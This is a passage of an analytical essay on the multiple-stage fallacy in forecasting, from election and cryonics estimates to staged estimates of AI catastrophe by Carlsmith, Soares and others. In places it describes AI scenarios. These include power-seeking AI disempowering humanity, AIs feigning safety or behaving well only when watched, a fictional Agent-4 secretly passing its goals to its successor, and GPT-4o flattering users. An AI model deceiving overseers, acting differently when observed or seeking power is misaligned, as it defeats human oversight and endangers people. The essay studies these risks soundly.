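The second error is to treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. Yudkowsky didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case. Arbital, however, gives the sixth stage as an example, because Trump won so many delegates in the fifth that there was no fight at the convention.

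It could have mattered a great deal. Suppose that a candidate with a majority of delegates is certain to be nominated, and that a candidate without one can still win a contested convention. Keep Silver's 50% for both the majority and the contested convention. The candidate's chance is then

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 75%

That is almost exactly what the markets gave Trump, and it needs no updating. So we can't tell from the gap between 25% and 74% which error Silver made, or whether he made either. If he thought party leaders could take the nomination away from a candidate with a majority, both stages were necessary, and he was only wrong about how likely they were to do it.

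The general formula for an outcome X and a stage S has two terms:

P(X) = P(S) × P(X given S) + P(not S) × P(X given not S)

Multiplying the stages keeps the first term and drops the second. That is harmless only when X almost never happens without S.

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks critics of new technology leave out the second term all the time. In *Technology Forecasting*, he describes a critic who looks for a way a particular system might fail, finds one and stops, when a forecaster has to ask whether *any* system might work. A critic of the Wright brothers could have correctly said that their methods would never lead to flight like a bird's, but people now fly in balloons, jets and helicopters. The Manhattan Project tried several ways of making material for an atomic bomb at once, because it needed only one to succeed.

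Those examples are all successes, so they can't show how often a technology with many possible routes still fails. Trying alternatives also takes time, which matters if the forecast has a deadline.

Gwern accepts that some stages can't be avoided. A law of physics might rule out every route, or every route might pass through the same difficult step. He compares two ways of producing a human genome with chosen traits. One breeds generations of embryos in the laboratory. This requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there is probably only one good way to do that. The other builds the genome from scratch, for which there are many competing methods. He expected building from scratch to arrive before embryo breeding, even though embryo breeding had a considerable head start.

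### Drifting toward the middle

Yudkowsky's third error is that most people avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Suppose an event takes 20 steps and each is 99% likely given the ones before. The event has an 82% chance of happening, but someone unwilling to go above 90% for any step will give it at most 12%. Yudkowsky adds that a skeptic with a motive will be tempted to list more stages.

Splitting a stage into smaller steps shouldn't change its overall probability. If a stage has a 50% chance and you split it into two equally likely steps, each step needs a probability of about 71%, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Someone who guesses 50% for each step gets 25% for the stage, which halves the original estimate without any new evidence.

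Yudkowsky thinks people who have read a lot about overconfidence are the most likely to make this mistake. The markets' 74% for Trump's last two stages had to be the product of something like a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance at the convention. (On Arbital the two figures are swapped.) Without a market to point to, he says, those numbers would have sounded terribly overconfident to anyone who had learned that things people call 90% likely happen less than 90% of the time.

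When the EA Forum reposted the essay, a commenter saw no particular evidence that this happens often and was much more worried about people who trust flimsy models too much. Another replied that, according to Yudkowsky, people warned about a bias may correct too little or too much and can't tell which.

Both worries can apply to the same forecast. Someone who assigns 50% to each of six steps makes no confident claim about any single step, but ends up more than 98% sure that the event won't happen.

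### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, which he called an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example". In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), Kaufman asked whether it was worth paying about $300 a year to sign up for cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. He decided that he would need at least a 1 in 33 chance that it would work. He listed 31 things that could go wrong, from botched paperwork to a future in which nobody wants to run his brain as a computer simulation.

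A year later he shortened the list to 24 and put it to five friends on a bus back from New York. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012) gives everyone's odds of success:

| Person | Odds of success |
|---|---|
| Kelly | 1:2 |
| Jim | 1:5 |
| Mick | 1:9 |
| Julia | 1:23 |
| Ben | 1:44 |
| Jeff | 1:1500 |

These answers are some evidence that a long list doesn't drive everybody's estimate to nearly zero. Kelly put the total chance of failure at only 35%, so Kelly must have given the average step about a 98% chance of going well.

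Kaufman's own estimate depended heavily on one question. After reading a comment by a neuroscientist, he thought it 95% likely that current freezing methods don't preserve enough of the brain. Kelly put that probability at 0%. Using Kelly's answer to this question alone would raise Kaufman's estimate twentyfold, to about 1 in 75. That is still lower than 1 in 33, so his other answers mattered too, but much of the disagreement was about how well freezing preserves the brain, which counting stages can't settle.

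When Kaufman posted the new list on Less Wrong, Yudkowsky called it a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick". He argued that the more finely you divide the causes of failure, the more probability people give to failure as a whole. Research on fault trees (charts of everything that could go wrong with a car, for example) gives this some support, since people rated a cause as more important when the chart showed it as two separate branches.

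Kaufman answered the 2016 essay point by point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). His estimates had been conditional from the start, as a footnote in the 2011 post explained. For example, he had thought it unlikely that simulating him would cost too much, because a world that could read a frozen brain would probably have cheap, powerful computers. He left out alternative routes because he saw only one serious route, and he put physical revival below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. He admitted that his first version had too many "other" categories, which together gave a 75% chance of failure, and said he had fixed this. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if the number had come out above his threshold.

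He conceded that it is very hard to imagine oneself properly surprised by several successes in a row. A commenter on the EA Forum took this point further. By Kaufman's figures, there was only about a 3% chance that freezing him and keeping him frozen would go well. If it did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a big, successful industry. In that world someone is also more likely to develop the technology for revival, and the commenter thought nine of Kaufman's ten obstacles to revival would become less likely. Kaufman had allowed for cheap computers, but making every such adjustment across some 30 estimates would be daunting.

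Gwern's essay also uses cryonics as an example of optional stages. He says it is invalid to multiply a 10% chance of dying in a hospital by a 10% chance that the cryonics company survives, and so on, because people can die elsewhere and a bankrupt company's patients need not thaw. But a reader of Kaufman's 2011 post had already pointed out that whenever a cryonics company had failed, no other company had taken over its bodies, and they had rotted. Someone therefore has to check whether a stage that looks optional is required in practice.

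So Kaufman may well have made the first error to some degree, as almost anyone would with such a long list. But he had already taken steps against all three errors, and Yudkowsky's essay didn't identify any number that was wrong.

### Is it a fallacy at all?

Several readers disliked the name. One asked whether the fallacy is to break an event into stages or to make the mistakes Yudkowsky describes while doing so. If the name covers both, people can dismiss an estimate just because it has stages. These readers thought Yudkowsky had done roughly that to Kaufman's estimate.

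Yudkowsky seems to reject the whole method. He wrote that he had never reasoned this way and didn't recommend it, and Arbital quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology." This is hard to reconcile with his advice in *Burdensome Details* to add up the absurdity of each claim in bits, which amounts to multiplying probabilities.

Kaufman pointed out that the method works well for businesses, which routinely estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, choosing a product and paying for it. He said multiplying the steps does "a lot better" than guessing the final share directly. Unlike Silver, a business can also count how many people who chose a product went on to pay, so its conditional probabilities come from data.

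The Good Judgment Project was a research program in which volunteers competed to forecast world events. One former participant recalled that the top forecasters broke questions into stages "all the time", and didn't remember anyone thinking this was inaccurate. This is one person's memory, passed on from a Facebook discussion. It suggests that good forecasters can use the method without obvious harm, but it doesn't show that the method made them good forecasters.

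### Too many routes

The same mistakes can also make an event look too likely. In the 2012 thread about *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, a commenter calculated the effect in both directions. If people won't give any step more than 99%, their total for a hundred steps will be below 37%. Refusing to give any route to the event less than 1% puts the total for a hundred independent routes above 63%, even if each route really has a 0.1% chance and the right total is under 10%.

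Yudkowsky acknowledged this in the same thread, writing that he could make cryonics sound almost certain by lumping the causes of failure into one or two big categories and dividing the paths to success ever more finely. He said he didn't do this "because I don't lie."

People can do it without lying, though, if they forget that routes may fail together. Suppose the two worlds from earlier now have six routes to some outcome, and each route fails 95% of the time in one world and 35% of the time in the other. Each route alone has a 35% chance of working. If the routes were independent, at least one would work 92.5% of the time. The correct figure is 63.2%, because in the first world they usually all fail.

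The same arithmetic applies when an outcome could happen by several routes. The outcome is avoided only if every route fails, and multiplying the separate chances of failure gives too low a probability for that conjunction, which makes the outcome look too likely. Someone who says "there are so many ways this could happen" therefore needs to check the same things as someone who says "so many things would have to go right".

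### Experiments on splitting questions

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a review on the EA Forum, found almost no research on whether multiplying the probabilities of separate stages improves forecasts of yes-or-no events. The review got its title after a reader pointed out that the evidence against the method was as weak as the evidence for it. It quotes a warning, from a 2006 survey of forecasting research, that splitting a task can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole or when the extra questions tire people out.

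The closest experiments with people tested estimates of quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating several components and multiplying them. Multiplying components greatly improved estimates of some large, unfamiliar numbers. Direct guesses at the annual number of car accidents in the United States were typically wrong by a factor of 93, while estimates built from components were wrong by a factor of less than 2. But the method often made estimates of smaller numbers worse. For the number of Argentines who move to the United States each year, the typical error grew from a factor of about 5 to about 47.

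MacGregor and Armstrong explain that errors in the same direction compound. If two components are each 20% too high, the product is 44% too high. The same is true of probabilities, so six conditional probabilities that are each 20% too low give a product about a quarter of what it should be.

In *Divide and conquer* (1993), another experiment on quantities, splitting an estimate into components made no significant difference to accuracy or calibration, but it did reverse the direction of the errors. People who estimated directly tended to go too low, and people who used components tended to go too high. So multiplying components doesn't always give low answers, at least for quantities.

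The most encouraging result for probabilities comes from *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*. Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, sometimes directly and sometimes by giving probabilities conditional on a related event, which the researchers then combined mathematically. The combined answers were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when students repeated the questionnaire. This suggests that people can give useful conditional probabilities, although general-knowledge questions are very different from a chain of six future events.

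Two more tests used AI forecasters and scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tried 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions. A prompt to decompose the event worsened the score by 0.007, and a prompt to make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from simpler parts) worsened it by 0.008. Neither difference was statistically significant.

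*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with a different method. For each of 500 questions, an AI system wrote three to five informative subquestions, then researched and forecast the answers. Gemini 3 Pro was given all this before making its final forecast, and its score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Because it didn't have to multiply the subquestion forecasts, the result is evidence that thinking about the parts helps, but not that their product is reliable. The extra research may also explain the gain, especially as it was done two days after the original research.

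Extra effort could also confound a test on people. A commenter on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, the Less Wrong version of the review, observed that asking someone to split a question makes them think about it for longer. The review suggests a simple experiment in which four forecasters spend 20 minutes on each question, splitting some questions chosen at random. Together they could make 70 forecasts in under six hours.

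### Checking a staged estimate

Until someone runs that experiment at a useful scale, anyone who meets a staged estimate can at least look for the three errors directly.

1. Ask whether the outcome could happen without each stage, and add the missing term if it could. Suppose a stage has a 60% chance, and the outcome is 50% likely if the stage happens and 20% likely if it doesn't. The total is 38%, and multiplying alone gives 30%.
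2. Before giving a number to a later stage, write down a believable story of how all the earlier ones succeeded. For cryonics, the story might be that freezing became popular and well funded. Then estimate the next stage in *that* world.
3. If one hidden factor affects many stages, describe an easy world and a hard one. Multiply the stages within each world first, and average the results afterwards, weighting each world by how likely it is.
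4. Merge two neighboring stages and estimate them as one. If the merged stage seems 60% likely but the two separate numbers multiply to 30%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.
5. Write the opposite outcome as a list of stages too. If Trump's nomination comes out at 2% and the nomination of somebody else at 10%, the lists have swallowed the other 88%.
6. Change one number at a time to see which of them the answer depends on. In Kaufman's case this leads straight to the question about brain tissue, which is a better use of an afternoon than arguing over the other 23.
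7. Make a direct estimate as well, preferably before seeing the product, from how often similar things have happened. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to errors that lean the same way, and a separate estimate may reveal them. If the two disagree by a factor of ten, look for the stage responsible before believing either.

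## What happened when people multiplied out the steps to AI catastrophe?

People were making step-by-step estimates about advanced AI years before Yudkowsky wrote about the mistakes in them. Physicist Michael Nielsen's blog post *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, from before 2011, split the Singularity into three steps: within 100 years, people build computers at least as intelligent as humans; those computers quickly make themselves far more intelligent; and the world then changes beyond recognition.

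Nielsen asked what range of probabilities a reasonable person could hold for each step. He thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to justify a probability below 10% or above 90% for either of the first two steps, and he allowed 20% to 90% for the last. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.2%, and the high ends give 73%.

An anonymous reader proposed an extra step, in which the new intelligences care about the physical world at all instead of disappearing into virtual worlds of their own. Nielsen replied that splitting a step in two can't change the total. That is mathematically correct, but splitting a step can change people's estimates. The reader answered that by Nielsen's own approach each half would get 20% to 90%, so the range for the original step would become 4% to 81%.

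### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) applied the method to catastrophe in much more detail. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The report is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

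Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
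| Some of them seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He found the third premise the hardest to judge. An AI might pretend to be safe so that people would use it, but only some AIs would have a reason to do this, and people would be watching for it. He expected ordinary testing to catch many other problems. But a company might use a system it had doubts about because the system was very profitable or rival companies were less careful.

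He gave the step from $1 trillion of damage to the loss of all human power only a 40% chance because the two are so far apart. A trillion dollars of damage is about what six Hurricane Katrinas would cause. But he also thought that a world where AI had already done that much harm would be in serious trouble.

Carlsmith had read Yudkowsky's essay and Kaufman's answer to it, and he warned his readers about the same three errors. But he kept the method, because an argument with few premises can hide how many assumptions it depends on. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he again chose to keep breaking claims into parts.

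As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to just under 5%. The 35% covers incentives and the difficulty of alignment, which multiply to 32% in the six-premise version. The 20% covers the last three premises, which multiply to 25%. The figures are close, but he was trying to keep them consistent and was used to thinking in six steps, so the agreement is weak evidence that he avoided the bias.

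He called the 5% a lower bound because it left out some cases, such as someone building an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for these. He also left out catastrophes in which people misuse an AI that does what they want. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

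Carlsmith had the same worry about his own argument that Yudkowsky had raised about Kurzweil. It seemed like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with already worried about AI, which he thought had probably distorted his judgment in the other direction. He tried to allow for both in his numbers, but only vaguely.

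In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the six premises. He had told one reviewer that he was thinking of raising the fifth, because an AI able to do $1 trillion of damage might often be able to take over completely. If he changed nothing else, he would have to raise that premise from 40% to 78% to reach 10%.

### Soares's 77%

That reviewer, Nate Soares, agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the risk was at least 5% but thought the real figure was far higher. He gave the three premises of the short version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

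Soares suspected that Carlsmith's estimate was low largely because of a tendency to choose middling probabilities. If every step is given a 50% probability, multiplying them gives 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two.

This explanation doesn't fit Carlsmith's numbers very well. If his estimates had simply drifted toward 50%, his six-premise total should have been about an eighth of his three-premise total, but both were about 5%. His consistency check may have hidden some drift, but it can't explain a gap between 5% and 77%.

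Soares also tried the experiment on himself. He guessed that his total would be lower with six premises than with three, and when he quickly filled in the six, he got 69%, down from 77%. He thought even 77% was probably too low, partly because of this effect.

Most of the gap comes from what the two men expect to happen. Carlsmith expected researchers to spend years working with gradually stronger systems and learning from their failures. Soares thought an AI that could do $1 trillion of damage would probably be close to one that could kill everybody, so people would get few chances to learn.

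Soares expected the world to waste any warning it did get. He wrote that COVID was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and he was sure the world still wouldn't ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this fairly persuasive, but pointed to the strong public reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which did far less harm. He thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people, governments might ban the research and threaten to bomb large computing centers. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change minds, but he thought an AI was unlikely to be strong enough to kill that many people and still too weak to kill everyone.

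Soares's other objection was that Carlsmith's argument needed only one premise to fail for humanity to avoid catastrophe. Carlsmith had also written the argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, and got a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares said this was the same calculation because it kept that assumption.

He wanted to see a list of things that must all go *right*. His example had three: at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%), and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it (60%). Multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival. He said these weren't his own numbers, and his later toy model has a much longer list.

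A person who accepted both lists would give 5% to catastrophe and 22.5% to survival, which leaves 72.5% assigned to neither outcome. But the three conditions in Soares's example may not all be necessary. If alignment is easy enough, people might survive with only five years to prepare.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do need many things to be true. Multiplying probabilities is the right way to assess a prediction that on New Year's Day lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. For other claims, he thought, forecasters need skill to choose steps that match the subject's actual structure. If one hidden factor affects several steps, the forecaster should make that factor a premise. Silver, for instance, could have asked how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

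For AI, Carlsmith suggested the hidden factor might be a fast takeoff, general incompetence in civilization's response, or "Eliezer is right about stuff". He saw no obvious reason for the technical difficulty of alignment to be linked to how soon AGI arrives. He also doubted that most of the risk lay in scenarios his premises left out.

Open Philanthropy collected several other reviews, with risk estimates from 0.00002% to 65%. Most of these estimates are the product of the reviewer's answers, but Daniel Kokotajlo put the risk at 65% even though his six answers multiply to 44%. He named the multiple-stage fallacy as one of his concerns. The lowest estimate came mainly from two extreme answers, 0.1% for alignment being much harder and 0.5% for the damage growing into a complete loss of human power, so a reluctance to give extreme probabilities can't explain it.

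### What the superforecasters thought

Open Philanthropy also paid for a test in which the company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's premises to its superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting world events. They first answered alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform and updated their answers in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

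| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |
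| Overall estimate | 5%, later above 10% | above 77% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave a 42% chance that the first three premises would all be true, twice Carlsmith's figure. But they put the chance of the last three, given the first three, at 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They expected people to build dangerous systems and then deal with them.

The superforecasters' 40% for the final premise depends on whether a future run by AI could still be a good one, which isn't really a matter for forecasting. Carlsmith thought it was largely a question of ethics, so he saw less reason to defer to them on it. Without that premise, their medians give a 0.5% chance that humanity permanently loses power, about a tenth of his figure.

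The survey asked them about the multiple-stage fallacy, including whether their product differed from the probability they would have given directly. The group's overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of its medians. That looks like the bias, but medians can produce a gap like this even when nobody is inconsistent. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises:

| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise | Product |
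|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 8% |

The two median answers multiply to 1%, although the median forecaster believes the probability is 8%. Testing for the fallacy requires comparing each person's product with their own direct estimate.

The wording of the questions mattered too. The superforecasters gave APS systems by 2070 an 80% chance, but in a separate set of questions they gave AGI by 2070 only 40%. The two terms are defined differently, but Carlsmith wasn't sure that justified so large a gap. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, more than double their overall figure for Carlsmith's argument, though it covers a much longer period.

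Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't moved him much, and their record was less proven on questions about the distant future. He also already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He counted the results of another forecasting tournament as evidence for the superforecasters' side. But one participant in it commented that their group had argued very little and that most of the superforecasters hadn't studied the arguments in any depth.

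### Ten conditions for transformative AGI

The lowest estimate from a long list of steps came from a forecast about AI's abilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in a contest that Open Philanthropy held to find arguments that might change its views on AI. The contest drew 135 entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

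They used "transformative AGI" to mean something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks for no more than a human would cost. They listed ten conditions for getting it by 2043.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| People invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI becomes cheap enough to compete with human wages | 16% |
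| People invent good, cheap robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electric power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a serious delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoided the simplest form of the conditioning mistake. They argued that reaching even 10% would take unreasonably high probabilities for the individual steps.

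That depends on which conditions you find doubtful. Ten conditions at 79% each multiply to about 10%. That 79% is lower than the paper's figures for pandemics and depressions, but well above its figures of 16% for costs, 40% for learning, and 46% for chips and power, which alone multiply to 3%.

Meeting the early conditions should also make the later ones more likely. If AGI learns faster than people and costs less, investors have a very strong reason to pay for chips and power stations, and the AGI can help design the robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant their estimates of 60% for robots and 46% for chips and power to be conditional, but these may still be too low.

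The year 2043 is still 17 years away, so nobody can score the forecast yet. But progress in 2025 and 2026 bears on several of the conditions:

- *Algorithms.* AI systems have proved famous open conjectures and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This makes 60% look low, although it doesn't show that the same methods will work for nearly every job.
- *Learning.* The evidence is weaker here, because a model can practice mathematics and programming on a computer at great speed, and it can't practice nursing that way.
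- *Cost.* Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That is evidence against the lowest number on the list, though the price of matching last year's performance isn't the price of an AGI.
- *Chips and power.* The Next Web (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, counted spending by five companies on data centers, equipment, energy and long leases. Money on that scale makes a massive expansion more likely, but the companies still have to get the chips and the electricity.

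If the conditions for algorithms, learning and cost were certain, and the other seven probabilities stayed the same, the forecast would rise from 0.4% to about 10%. If robots, chips and power were also certain, it would rise to 38%. The remaining doubt comes from regulation, delays caused by AI, wars, pandemics and depressions, and good benchmark scores provide little evidence about those.

Even if the 0.4% estimate is accurate, the risk of catastrophe could still be 1% or more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that superhuman AGI that is expensive to run would fall far short of their bar. An AI could be dangerous even if it costs more than a human worker and has no robots, and Carlsmith's first premise sets a much lower bar than theirs.

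### Bentham's Bulldog and the charge of fallacy

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied probabilities in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, although he knew about the multiple-stage fallacy. He listed five ways people might avoid being killed or disempowered by misaligned AI.

| Way of escaping | Chance that it works | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
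| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods work where ordinary training failed | 70% | 8.1% |
| An AI tries something terrible too early, and people shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| Even a superintelligent AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He accepted that the fallacy is a real error but didn't think he was committing it, because he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier ways of avoiding catastrophe had failed. He thought Silver's case was different because a Trump who had survived three stages would very likely survive the rest, whereas a misaligned AI that has given no warning still isn't guaranteed to kill everyone.

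Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good and that the blogger had avoided the most obvious mistakes. But he thought telling yourself you have conditioned on the earlier stages doesn't mean you have done it well enough, and he accused the blogger of all three of Yudkowsky's errors.

His evidence was a remark that the "outside view" on each step, which judges it by how similar cases usually turn out, leaves a lot of uncertainty. Harms replied that nobody can take this view of a step that exists only in a very particular imagined world. He gave the example of humanity having to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for 100 years. A person who knows nothing special about 2093 might think a 99% chance of surviving that year sounds reasonable, but using 99% for every year gives a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

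Conditioning matters most for the blogger's second and third stages. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, alignment is probably harder than he thought, so better methods are also less likely to work. Yet he gives both stages the same 70% chance of success. Lowering the third stage to 40% would double the total probability of catastrophe to 5.2%, and the failure of ordinary training might also affect the last two stages. His 70% for the third stage could still be right, because researchers might respond to that failure by working much harder, but he would need a reason for it.

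Harms also objected to counting the chance that nobody builds superintelligence, because the book argues that everyone will die *if* somebody builds it. Dividing by the 90% chance that somebody does build it only raises the estimate from 2.6% to 2.9%.

Much of their disagreement is about today's AI. The blogger wrote that training a model on text and then rewarding it for behavior people like seems to produce "a creature we like". Harms thought no existing AI was aligned, and that most look friendly only because they are too weak to do much damage. He pointed to Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, xAI's Grok, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began flattering users after training on human approval. The blogger then conceded that earlier models lacked agency rather than being nice. If so, their good behavior is weaker evidence for his 70%.

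Harms had also called the blogger more confident of a good outcome than the average expert. A reader of *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replied that the median in a large 2024 survey of AI experts was 5%, which is fairly close to the blogger's 2.6%. Adding the blogger's separate 8% for misuse would put him above that median.

He called it "totally fucking insane" that the risk was as high as 2.6%, said a misaligned superintelligence was more likely to kill the reader than a car accident was, and encouraged people to take jobs in alignment.

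### The pessimists' own long list

Harms's example about surviving every year until 2126 shows that the same trick can make *survival* look improbable. A Less Wrong dialogue between an invented pessimist and an invented optimist includes the objection that a common argument for AI catastrophe uses this trick.

The pessimist starts from the point at which AI becomes too strong for people to correct. Until then, people can test an AI and fix what goes wrong, but afterward a mistake may be fatal. The pessimist argues that if two dozen things change between the two periods, people won't foresee them all, and some of their solutions will fail on the first real attempt.

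The optimist asks whether this is just the multiple-stage fallacy again. If good behavior has a 95% chance of surviving each of 24 independent changes, it has only a 29% chance of surviving them all. For a 90% chance overall, it would need a 99.6% chance of surviving each change, which sounds absurdly confident. By the same reasoning, AI could never have learned to make pictures people enjoy, because it would have had to get hands, birds, colors and composition all right. Image generators learned all of these because the problems weren't independent.

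The hidden factor here could be whether an AI has learned something like the values its makers intended. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it has, and that its good behavior has a 99.9% chance of surviving each change if it has and a 90.1% chance if it hasn't. The average is still 95% per change, but the chance of surviving all 24 changes rises from 29% to 53%.

One reader joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. The reader wrote that breaking an event into stages isn't a mistake, and that too many people on Less Wrong had remembered the fallacy's name but skipped the explanation of the actual mistakes.

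The same reader then applied this to AI companies. If a team consistently notices and fixes problems only after they occur, we should expect it to miss the next one too. There is more reason to hope it will prevent the fatal one if it has regularly prevented problems while the stakes were low. That track record can be more informative than the number of things that might change.

The optimist's objection doesn't refute the pessimist. If one uncorrected failure is enough to kill everyone, survival requires every change to go well. The pessimist can also argue that an AI may behave well in tests because it detects that people are watching, so its good record before a change would be poor evidence of what it will do afterward. But the pessimist has to argue for this directly, because counting two dozen changes doesn't establish it.

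### Forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. AI experts were more accurate than superforecasters and the public but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic about progress than most people, but he still predicted a top score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

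These errors are most relevant to the early steps of the staged estimates. If Carlsmith had been certain that people would build APS systems by 2070, his original total would have risen from 5.1% to 7.9%. If the superforecasters had been certain about both APS systems and the incentives to build them, the product of their medians would have risen only from 0.2% to 0.3%, because nearly all their optimism is about the later steps.

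The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, found something similar when it brought together people who were worried about AI and people who weren't. It looked for questions whose answers would change their minds, and questions about progress in many AI abilities didn't seem to be strong ones. The worried group's most important questions tended to be about alignment, while the skeptics' were more often about lethal technologies and whether people would observe AIs seeking power in harmful ways.

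Faster progress can still affect the later steps. It leaves less time for alignment research and new laws. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give much better odds if AGI came after 2070. But faster progress might also give researchers better AI tools for the same work, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Carlsmith had hesitated to defer to superforecasters on long-range questions about AI. Todd's results show that they missed by a lot over 18 months, which is a reason to trust their 1% estimate less. But someone who badly underestimated OpenAI's revenue could still be right that people will shut down a dangerous AI in time.

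## Do detailed AI scenarios such as AI 2027 commit the fallacy?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who put the risk at 65% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, is better known for writing stories about the future than for multiplying probabilities. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April, tells a story with specific dates about a fictional company called OpenBrain, which builds a series of AIs named Agent-1 to Agent-5, each of which helps build the next. Agent-4 has goals of its own and secretly passes them on to Agent-5. In one of the story's two endings, humanity is gone by 2035.

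AI 2027, which Less Wrong's readers voted up to nearly 700 points, looks like just what *Burdensome Details* warned against. Yudkowsky had told his readers to ask where a detail such as China in a futurist's prediction came from. AI 2027 includes a race against China, a troubled president and 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking at 50 times human speed.

### From distributions to stories

Sixteen years earlier, SIAI had tried to replace stories about the future of AI with probability distributions. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) presented The Uncertain Future, a web application that collected these distributions from its users. A distribution spreads 100% over all the possible answers to a question, such as when someone will build human-level AI.

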